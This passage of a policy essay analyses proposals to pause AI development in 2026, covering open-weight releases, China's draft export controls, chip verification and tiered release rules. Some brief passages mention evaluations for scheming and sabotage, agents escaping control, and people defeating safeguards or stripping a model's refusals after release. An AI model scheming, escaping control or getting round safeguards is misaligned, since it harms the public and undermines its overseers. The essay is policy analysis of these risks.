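MIRI's draft treaty would limit this independence. A cluster of 18 H100s is over its limit, so the owner would have to keep the chips where government inspectors could monitor them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that continuing as now is much more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that followed its orders, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. They argue that a halt would prevent this and allow time to set up better institutions. To limit abuse, they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear sites.

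The estimate of one to ten people assumes that a single company gets well ahead of everyone else. Open-weight developers currently match hosted models within months, so several companies, and then the public, would have a similar system soon after the first. If progress stays gradual, that may be soon enough to prevent such a concentration of power. But Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems could take over AI research and reach superintelligence within months or a few years. A company might then turn a four-month lead into a much longer one, and it would have little reason to publish its weights. Open weights would therefore give the least protection if AI systems took over AI research, which is the situation Scher and colleagues fear most.

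Their comparison is less convincing for AI short of superintelligence. They list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI as a tool. Existing models may already be good enough for some of this, and the draft would let governments keep using them. Those governments would also know where almost every large group of chips was. A ruler could use today's models against the opposition and send inspectors to examine its computers.

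The draft also leaves a great deal up to the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of the Executive Council governing the treaty. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes, which would allow quick responses. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project". If that project then built a superintelligence, the people who controlled it would have the same power that Scher and colleagues don't want company executives to have. The halt would have given the world years to agree on rules for those people, which is an advantage over a race, but it would have postponed the concentration of power without ruling it out.

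The reply is more persuasive the more likely a company is to build a controllable superintelligence soon. The inspectors are the smaller danger if that is likely, but if it is unlikely, governments would gain intrusive powers at once to prevent something that might never happen. MIRI's main reason for a halt is a separate danger, a superintelligence that nobody could control, but that would not leave a few people in power. Scher and colleagues also compare their draft mainly with no halt at all. A pause with a higher training limit and a fixed end date would stop less research, but it would need fewer inspectors and give governments less opportunity to keep their new powers.

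### Commercial interests and a ban on open weights

MIRI has no models or chips to sell, although it has campaigned for a halt and has a cause to defend. Most others in this debate stand to gain or lose money. Kahn reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. The company is preparing to go public, possibly at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Free models that do the same work threaten that income. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. The economist Luis Garicano argues in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* that frontier companies worry about open-weight models because these models threaten their profits, and that a ban would leave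 the field to "trusted developers".

Nvidia gains from open weights because every organisation that runs its own model needs chips. It would lose sales if the government adopted Anthropic's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China. At the time of the letter, US rules allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Other signatories rent out open models, invest in start-ups that use them, or publish models of their own and want more users. Perplexity, an AI search company that signed the letter, told WKAR that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. That scepticism should also apply to companies that ask not to be regulated.

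Commercial interests do not fully explain who took which side. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google signed the letter although, like Anthropic, they depend on selling closed models. They may have given up little by signing, since the letter commits nobody to publish anything.

A company's financial interest in an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake, and they disagree about whether wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, so if an interest refuted a claim, both positions would be refuted. An interest is a reason to look for what a company has left out and to test its claims against other evidence. CAISI and Irregular tested some of Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3, and their results supported those findings. A company's claims deserve less trust when outsiders can't check them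 and more when they go against its interest, as with the concession in Nvidia's letter that modified versions of open-weight models are difficult to trace or reverse.

Anthropic and Nvidia both publicly oppose a blanket ban on open-weight models. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He was responding to reports that officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but do little about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight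 AI models* (2026).

These statements may not cover everything companies ask for in private. PPC Land cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that leading laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei's statement, but it is a reason to ask for records of any meetings where a ban was proposed.

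Nvidia and Anthropic differ on restrictions short of a ban. Nvidia and the other signatories oppose "premature restrictions" but don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. Amodei agrees with them that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. But he doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, especially in biology, where building a defence could take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

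Applying the same test to every model would help companies that sell hosted models. A hosted model might pass because of its provider's safeguards, while the same model with published weights would have to pass without them. That difference is justified if the danger is real, but neither the companies that sell hosted models nor those that profit from open weights should decide what counts as a pass.

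## Could a pause bind open-weight developers in other countries?

Congress can order OpenAI or Meta to stop training, but not Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most laboratories that publish near-frontier weights are outside US jurisdiction, as Krikorian points out. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies could continue training models and publishing their weights.

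Americans could still get the new models, because weights are files that can be sent across borders. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes fit on one large hard disk, and an office with a one-gigabit connection could download them in about twelve and a half hours. A US ban on using Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, as Amodei has argued, and it would not apply to anyone abroad. Commey lists foreign releases as one way an attacker can get a substitute for a model that a laboratory has withheld.

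A pause could therefore bind these developers only with the help of their own governments. For most of the leading ones, that means China's.

### What China allows

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against treating that line as settled policy. Xi then said that AI must stay secure and controllable, and China's rules on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

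The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes Chinese officials already meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the matter more urgent.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. It would add 23 AI technologies, banning the export of six and requiring a licence for 17. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, exporting a model's core technology would require a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion weights, or had world-leading ability. Core technology includes the weights, copies of the model saved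 partway through training, source code and training methods.

According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the third condition is a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. The article names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models with enough weights to meet the second condition. A model normally drops out of the top ten as newer ones overtake it, but if nobody trained new models during a pause, it could stay there, and remain controlled, for years.

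How a developer supplies the model abroad matters as much as its size, according to the commerce ministry's explanation in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How people abroad get a controlled model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| The developer open-sources it | Export with an automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Export that may get an automatic licence |
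| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| It is already public | Outside the controls |

A Chinese company would thus need ordinary permission to install a model for one foreign bank, but would get automatic permission to release it to everyone. The ministry says the automatic route amounts to approval on filing. The ministry doesn't define "open source", so it's not certain that models published without their data or training code would qualify.

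An automatic licence still requires the developer to tell the ministry before publishing, and the ministry could later start refusing. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. Automatic licences would not help with technologies on the banned list, since China licenses only restricted ones. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the banned list includes models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", its most sensitive class, and AI for producing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. It is unclear whether the entry on malicious code or the one on software flaws would cover a general model that is very good at hacking, such as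 GLM-5.3.

Only one part of this is in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any listed technology, including when they license model weights for use abroad. Within a week, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered and completed open releases (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). Registration has not stopped even the largest releases. On 4 November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose 2.8 trillion weights put it well above the proposed limit.

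The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December. Until the final version appears, foreign users can't be sure of future supply. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, raises this concern for Indian businesses built on DeepSeek and Qwen. During the consultation, Alibaba decided to withhold Qwen4-Max. The proposal may have influenced that decision, but Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself.

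### Why does Beijing tolerate open release?

One explanation is industrial strategy. Krikorian thinks China is betting that if the rest of the world builds on Chinese models, it will shape the technology even without having the single best one. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The draft's treatment of open releases fits this explanation well.

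Krywko attributed Moonshot's releases to a shortage of chips for serving customers. If that is right, companies with plenty of computing power should keep their best weights private, and so far they seem to. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, while Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro. But this evidence covers only two companies, and the shortage explains their choices better than it explains the government's.

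Beijing may also see the risk differently. Chinese officials take AI risks seriously, at least in public. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state-media defence of the draft, blames "uncontrolled and unregulated proliferation" for creating risks and gives AI-written malicious code as its example. The ministries seem to think the danger lies in particular abilities and data, and that most open models are harmless, but a general model's hacking ability comes with its weights.

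The draft may also be a bargaining tool. The ministry calls it routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance". In 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

These motives can coexist, but they imply different responses to a proposed pause. A government that wants AI widely adopted would gladly keep publishing weights while American laboratories stopped. If companies release weights mainly because they are short of chips, an offer of chips might persuade them to keep more weights private, although the chips would also help them train new models. A government worried about hacking might agree to restrict models' hacking abilities and little else.

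### What each lever reaches

Governments that want to influence developers abroad have several levers, most of which act on computing power.

| Lever | Future training | Running published models | Copies already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow it | Limit how many copies new chips can run | No effect |
| Data-centre inspections | Can find large illegal runs | Can find large-scale use | No effect on files kept elsewhere |
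| Monitoring of chip use | Can stop runs on monitored chips | Can restrict use on monitored chips | No effect on other chips |
| Sanctions on a developer | Make chips and money harder to get | Can end hosting by companies that obey | No effect |
| Rules for download sites | Little effect | Little effect | Slow further copying |

Chip export controls are the only measure in the table that the United States already uses against China on a large scale. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls slow training but don't cap it, because a laboratory with half the chips can run them for twice as long. They may also encourage open release. If Moonshot publishes weights because it lacks the chips to serve its customers, a tighter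 supply gives it more reason to publish.

Sanctions would hurt a company with American business to lose, such as Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud. They would do less harm to a laboratory that earns most of its money in China and gives its weights away, because it earns nothing from the downloads it would lose. The main US sanctions statute also exempts informational materials such as books and films, and a publisher could argue that the exemption covers model weights.

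Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to take down a model. Casual users might then give up, but more determined ones could go to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or get the file from another user. Hugging Face could match exact copies automatically, but even slight fine-tuning changes the file, so it would struggle to recognise modified versions and would have to compare or test them. Removing the model would also deny it to defenders who rely on free downloads.

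Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology is for each measure that a halt might need. They gave their top rating to limiting open release, meaning that it faces no technical hurdle. They gave their lowest rating, for technology without a working prototype, to three measures that could still restrain a copy after publication: models that run only on specific hardware, models that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous abilities, and monitoring of consumer chips. For now, a foreign government's decision before publication matters far more than anything other governments can do afterwards.

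### How could rivals check each other?

A treaty between the United States and China could not rest on trust, since each would gain by secretly continuing development while the other stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides compute governance into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and compares it with taxation. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for unpaid tax. For AI, chip makers and cloud companies would check customers before selling to them, and inspectors would later compare the companies' records with the chips they found.

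Verification might start with each side declaring its data centres and chips. Manufacturers' sales records would provide a second list, and inspectors could visit the sites to count the chips. They would then need to know what the chips were doing without reading the other side's code. Measurements of electricity use and traffic between chips can help them distinguish training a model from running one. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites using satellites, informants and records of electricity use.

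Barnett and colleagues consider sales tracking, inspections and data-centre-level monitoring technically ready. They give low ratings to chips that report their own location and to software that monitors the computing work, which an operator may be able to subvert. An early agreement would therefore depend mostly on in-person inspections, and each government would have to admit the other's inspectors.

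A small error in counting chips could hide a large training run. If a country has a million chips as powerful as the H100 and inspectors account for 99% of them, 10,000 are missing. If somebody has connected those chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they can perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. An annual inspection could miss the run because it could start and finish between visits.

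The size of cluster that triggers monitoring matters for the same reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulatory proposals often use a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the maximum rate of about 100,000 H100s. The hidden cluster in the example would be far too small to trigger monitoring at that threshold, even if its owner declared it. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover it, but would require inspecting many more sites.

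Rival states could more easily verify a halt to chip production. Barnett and colleagues observe that a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and that satellite images and electricity use can show whether a factory is running. Neither side would have to see the other's models. They think a moratorium on production could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough, perhaps without controls on existing chips. In 2025 they cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, so each year before a moratorium begins leaves many more chips in circulation. A moratorium would also deny new chips to people with no interest in frontier models, and anyone could keep running and fine-tuning public models on existing chips.

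### Chips and countries outside the agreement

An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss data centres that companies from both countries run elsewhere. China's draft would make such sites easier to build, because it offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that export technology to their own computing centres abroad. Inspectors would need access to data centres based on who owns them as well as where they are, and cloud companies everywhere would have to check who was renting large numbers of chips.

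A state that refused to join could buy or smuggle chips and train whatever models it liked. Published weights would save it much of the work, because it could start from a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and use its computing power for further training. Anyone with a cluster too small for inspectors to notice could do the same more slowly.

Members of the agreement could respond by refusing to sell chips to the state or by imposing sanctions. Barnett and colleagues also discuss *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 plan in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The threat might work against a large data centre, though it could start a wider conflict. It would be useless against weights that thousands of people have already copied, which is presumably why the plan also calls for keeping model weights secure.

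### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The US government has not publicly asked China for a pause, and President Trump opposes one at home. At the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, short for superintelligence, is his preferred name for AI. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

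US domestic policy relies on cooperation from companies. American developers voluntarily share unreleased models with government testers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the president's order against mandatory licensing keeps this sharing voluntary. US testers have no comparable arrangement with Chinese laboratories, so they generally have to wait until Chinese models are publicly available.

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Before that meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He also warned against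 illusions about their differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the meeting as friendly despite friction over chips, and reports that they are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

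Open weights don't appear in these accounts of the dialogue. Before the summit, the newspaper listed the subjects as hacking, biological weapons, agents that escape control, military use and mass surveillance. Published weights are relevant to several of these, and especially to the incident channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure, after which one government would need to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. If the agents used downloaded Chinese weights, the developer and Beijing might not know who was running them.

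Talks on testing before release could raise the issue of open weights more directly. If two governments agreed on how to measure hacking ability, they would soon have to decide what to do about a model that scored too high, including whether its developer could still publish its weights.

### Would China take the lead or join?

Opponents of a pause argue that stopping without China would give it the lead. The narrow gap between the two countries' models supports their argument. So does Chinese policy, because the October draft would control what leaves China but would not limit training there.

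How much the United States would lose by pausing alone depends partly on whether Chinese developers kept releasing their weights. If Moonshot took the lead and released its weights, American companies could run the best model in the world, but they would not control the development of later models. If the Chinese government used its new powers to block the release, American companies would lose access to the best model too. Tighter Chinese export rules would therefore make a unilateral American pause riskier, even though they would also reduce the spread of dangerous models.

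Supporters of an agreement can point to China's own interest in controlling AI. According to Xinhua's account in Rediff, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Beijing also has the means to bind its developers. It can call the leading companies to a meeting, and it now requires them to register before they send listed technology abroad. If it decided to stop open releases above some level of danger, it could probably do so faster than Congress could.

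However, China's wish for control might not lead to a treaty, because China could keep its strongest models at home, continue training and consider them safely controlled. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But whether China would refuse a pause is untested, because Washington has shown no sign of offering one.

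A narrower agreement on releasing models with strong hacking abilities looks more realistic. Both governments have already acted separately on that worry. The United States ordered Anthropic's models offline, and China proposed banning exports of AI for malicious code. How far Beijing will go depends on the final version of China's catalogue. If open releases keep their automatic licences whatever a model can do, the two sides will have little to agree on. But the ministry may begin to refuse licences for models that are too good at hacking, and Washington could then offer to match that limit.

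## What lies between full release and full closure during a pause?

Governments can do far more about a model's weights before publication than afterwards, and they have options between banning a release and leaving it to the developer. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed rules that would delay some releases or limit who gets a copy. In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted such rules for its own models.

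To compare the proposals, suppose a French laboratory finishes a model called Alder in September, after a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder is two months behind the best hosted models overall and contains no more biological knowledge than existing open-weight models. But it finds and exploits software flaws as well as the models that hosted providers reserve for vetted users, and far better than any open-weight model. In October, a five-year pause on all training above 10²⁵ FLOP begins, and everyone obeys it. The laboratory had planned to publish Alder's weights in November.

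### Widening access in steps

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives one account of staged release. In it, Thinking Machines, which developed the open-weight model Inkling, explains how it hopes to publish stronger models. The company makes every decision. It considers whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against misuse are ready, then chooses the most open form of access that the evidence supports.

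The laboratory might start by giving a small group of defenders API access to Alder, as in Commey's defender-first window. It could next let vetted defenders fine-tune Alder on the laboratory's servers to build software repair tools, and let vetted safety researchers examine the model's inner workings. Monitored public access would then show what kinds of misuse people attempt. The laboratory might publish the weights after that, but completing the earlier stages wouldn't automatically lead to publication.

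Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful of these stages for open-weight developers. Customers bring their own data and training methods, while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor or end the work. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, believes this captures most of the benefits of openness. But a customer could lose access overnight, as Fable 5's users did. The law would determine whether hosted fine-tuning could continue during a pause. The Sanders-Casar Act would forbid anyone to fine-tune Alder, while MIRI's draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

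Before deciding whether to publish Inkling's weights, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested the model on weapons and hacking, and another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. It found nothing that added materially to the risk from existing open-weight models, so it published the weights.

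Alder would fail that comparison in hacking, and it is unclear what the laboratory should do next. Thinking Machines admits that it has not decided what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, what should stop progress, or how to measure defenders' readiness. Until someone answers these questions, a developer that needs the publicity of a release can find a reason to move to the next stage.

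The company is also studying whether developers can remove dangerous abilities and keep the rest. Much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, and early studies suggest that leaving these out of the training data weakens a model in that area without harming unrelated abilities. This would not help Alder, because the laboratory would have to retrain it from the beginning, which the pause forbids. The method may also not work for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, so there may be no separate set of documents to leave out.

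### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues would give public bodies a larger role, with national AI safety institutes setting the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Before releasing a model, its developer would need credible evidence that the risks were under control. This evidence could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that links specific safety claims to test results.

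Most models would probably stay in the open tier. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could offer the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. The developer could also use a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers experiment on the model without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

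Alder would presumably go to verified researchers or into a sandbox. Verified researchers could do almost everything that publication allows, but each copy could leak. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Suppose 20 institutions hold Alder, each with a 1% chance of a leak per year. Over a five-year pause, the chance of at least one leak is

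1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A sandbox is therefore much better suited to a long pause, although researchers have less freedom in one.

DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December, has more definite tiers but no outside decision-maker. Before publishing any model, the company tests it for hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as 刘 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). It runs these tests without the filters on its hosted service, because a downloaded copy wouldn't have them. It then compares the model with existing ones in each area.

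DeepSeek classes a model as L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, and can publish it after ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the frontier is L2. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an L2 model needs a further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from the company's ethics committee, and DeepSeek must consider releasing it in stages. A model at or above the frontier is L3, and DeepSeek won't publish its weights unless the risk analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the company's limit by a documented safety margin.

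Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model can trail the leaders overall and still have a worrying ability in one area. Under these rules, Alder would be L3 because of its hacking ability. The laboratory could still sell access to it, since DeepSeek approves hosted services and published weights separately.

When the risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removal would be difficult during a pause because it usually takes more training. The policy's main weakness is its committee. It has at least seven members, from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such commitments when safety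 conflicts with commercial interests.

### A red line for weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a narrower rule, under which governments would agree to prohibit releasing the weights of models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist. They compare releasing such weights to publishing a recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone could then use indefinitely. They consider it implausible that companies could keep weights safe from a superpower's spies, but think public release may be far worse than such a theft, because terrorists are much more likely than states to build biological weapons.

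People could still use such a model on its provider's servers. Virologists who proved their identity would get access to abilities that anonymous customers lacked, and the provider could cut off anyone who misused those abilities. Government testers would check the safeguards, partly because much of what is known about these weapons is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing, and would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause major harm.

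Alder lacks expert-level skill in virology, so the laboratory could publish it in November unless governments had set a second threshold for hacking. The proposal leaves room for one, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about attacks on critical infrastructure. But that threshold would be harder to set, because thousands of companies need to find flaws in their own software, whereas few people need a model with expert virology skills on a private computer.

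Even the biological threshold needs better tests than developers have now. Wallace and colleagues could measure how well gpt-oss answered questions about laboratory procedures, but not whether a novice using it would succeed in a laboratory.

### Exemptions below a line

A limit on training compute avoids these difficulties, because anyone who stays below a set number of operations is free to publish. The Sanders-Casar pause would work this way, while the FRONTIER Act would consider revenue and spending as well as compute.

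However, a model below the line can still be dangerous. The laboratory could use Alder's answers to train a smaller model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model might inherit much of Alder's hacking ability, but it would be exempt if the law counted only the operations in its own training.

The European Union's AI Act combines a compute threshold with the European Commission's judgement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of freely licensed models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those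 of the most advanced ones, so it could designate the small copy of Alder.

Alder is above the threshold. The laboratory would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Alder would cross it. The laboratory could argue that Alder doesn't match the most advanced models, but the hacking results would make this hard. It would then have to carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties bans publication or sets a fixed level of risk above which the weights must stay private.

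The exemption also fits poorly with staged release. A licence that allows only research use doesn't count as open source under the Commission's guidelines, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, a cautious developer that licensed its weights only for research would therefore have more paperwork than one that let anyone use them for any purpose.

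People who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of its original training compute, which for Alder is 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold exempts hospitals and small firms that fine-tune Alder, but it also exempts someone who removes the model's refusals in an afternoon.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute think tank, proposes giving laboratories an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal was designed for competition with China rather than a pause. But laboratories that want to coordinate a slowdown need similar legal protection, and Congress could require them to release older weights in return. Open-weight developers would then have more models to work with while the leading laboratories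 kept their strongest ones private.

### Where the rules differ

| Rule | Who decides | What happens to Alder's weights | What open developers could still do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | They stay private while access widens | Fine-tune Alder on its servers, if the pause allows it | A measure of defenders' readiness |
| Public tiers | The developer, within thresholds set by public institutes | Approved researchers get them, or they stay in a sandbox | Publish lower-risk models | Agreed thresholds |
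| DeepSeek's tiers | A company committee | They stay private unless there is a safety margin | Publish models weaker than the best open-weight one | A way for outsiders to check the margin |
| Weapons red line | Governments, by agreement | The laboratory can publish them, unless the line covers hacking | Publish almost everything | Tests of practical laboratory help |
| EU AI Act | The developer, supervised by the Commission | The laboratory can publish them after meeting extra duties | Publish, with fewer duties below 10²⁵ FLOP | A fixed limit on acceptable risk |
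| Antitrust exchange | Independent evaluators | They stay private until Alder passes | Build on older models from closed laboratories | A pass mark |

A developer or government can reverse a decision to grant access as long as the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. It can close an API or a sandbox the same day, but it can't be sure of recovering a copy of the weights from a verified researcher.

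The rules for Alder differ mostly because some compare a model with others and some set a fixed level of danger. DeepSeek's tiers are comparative, and so was the decision to publish Inkling. A comparative rule normally loosens as other developers catch up, and at UK AISI's estimated lag, Alder would no longer stand out by about April. During the pause, other developers might not catch up, so Alder could remain in DeepSeek's highest tier for all five years.

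That result is sensible because the pause also makes Alder's release matter more. But one careless developer can weaken a test that compares a new model with existing open-weight models, as Inkling's did. If a laboratory outside the pause published an equally good hacking model, releasing Alder or any similar model would add little risk by that test. Alder would stay in DeepSeek's highest tier because it would still match the frontier. A fixed capability limit would also stay the same after such a release. It seems wise to use fixed limits for abilities such as designing pathogens, where each additional public model may help another attacker, and comparisons for other abilities.

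### How would the pause end?

Alder's laboratory would want to know how long it had to wait. Finke studies this question for an agreement between China and NATO members that limits training compute. A relaxation condition is an event that allows the limit to rise, and a termination condition is one that ends the agreement.

Finke grades possible conditions on four qualities. An accurate condition is met only if the risk has fallen. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two are how much freedom a country keeps to act on its own judgement and whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

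| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

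A fixed term is easy to check but isn't tied to safety. Developers who expected the pause to end on time could spend the last year preparing enormous training runs. Companies' own pauses have the same weakness. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to 刘, but nobody can be sure two months will be enough.

Progress in preparedness is more accurate. It includes safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. But it is hard to decide when there has been enough progress. Countries could appoint a council of experts, but Finke points out that they would first have to agree on what to ask. A council asked about the risk of human extinction over 25 years might approve a higher limit while a government worried about mass unemployment still objected. Özcan and colleagues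 describe a similar problem in biology. The US National Academies of Sciences and the research organisation RAND agreed that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but they focused on different kinds of AI and conveyed very different levels of urgency.

More specific tests could replace the council's general opinion. Finke cites an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but after the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A condition based on this test would need far more testing than the paid testers provided. A system that passed would be safe only behind its provider's safeguards, so the result could justify more training of hosted models but not the release of any weights.

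Countries could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents. That is fairly easy to verify, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident. And a quiet period with today's models doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe.

Most treaties let members leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal many members still don't recognise. Finke would allow withdrawal at four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a frontier data centre that quickly and members would want time to respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every capable country had signed.

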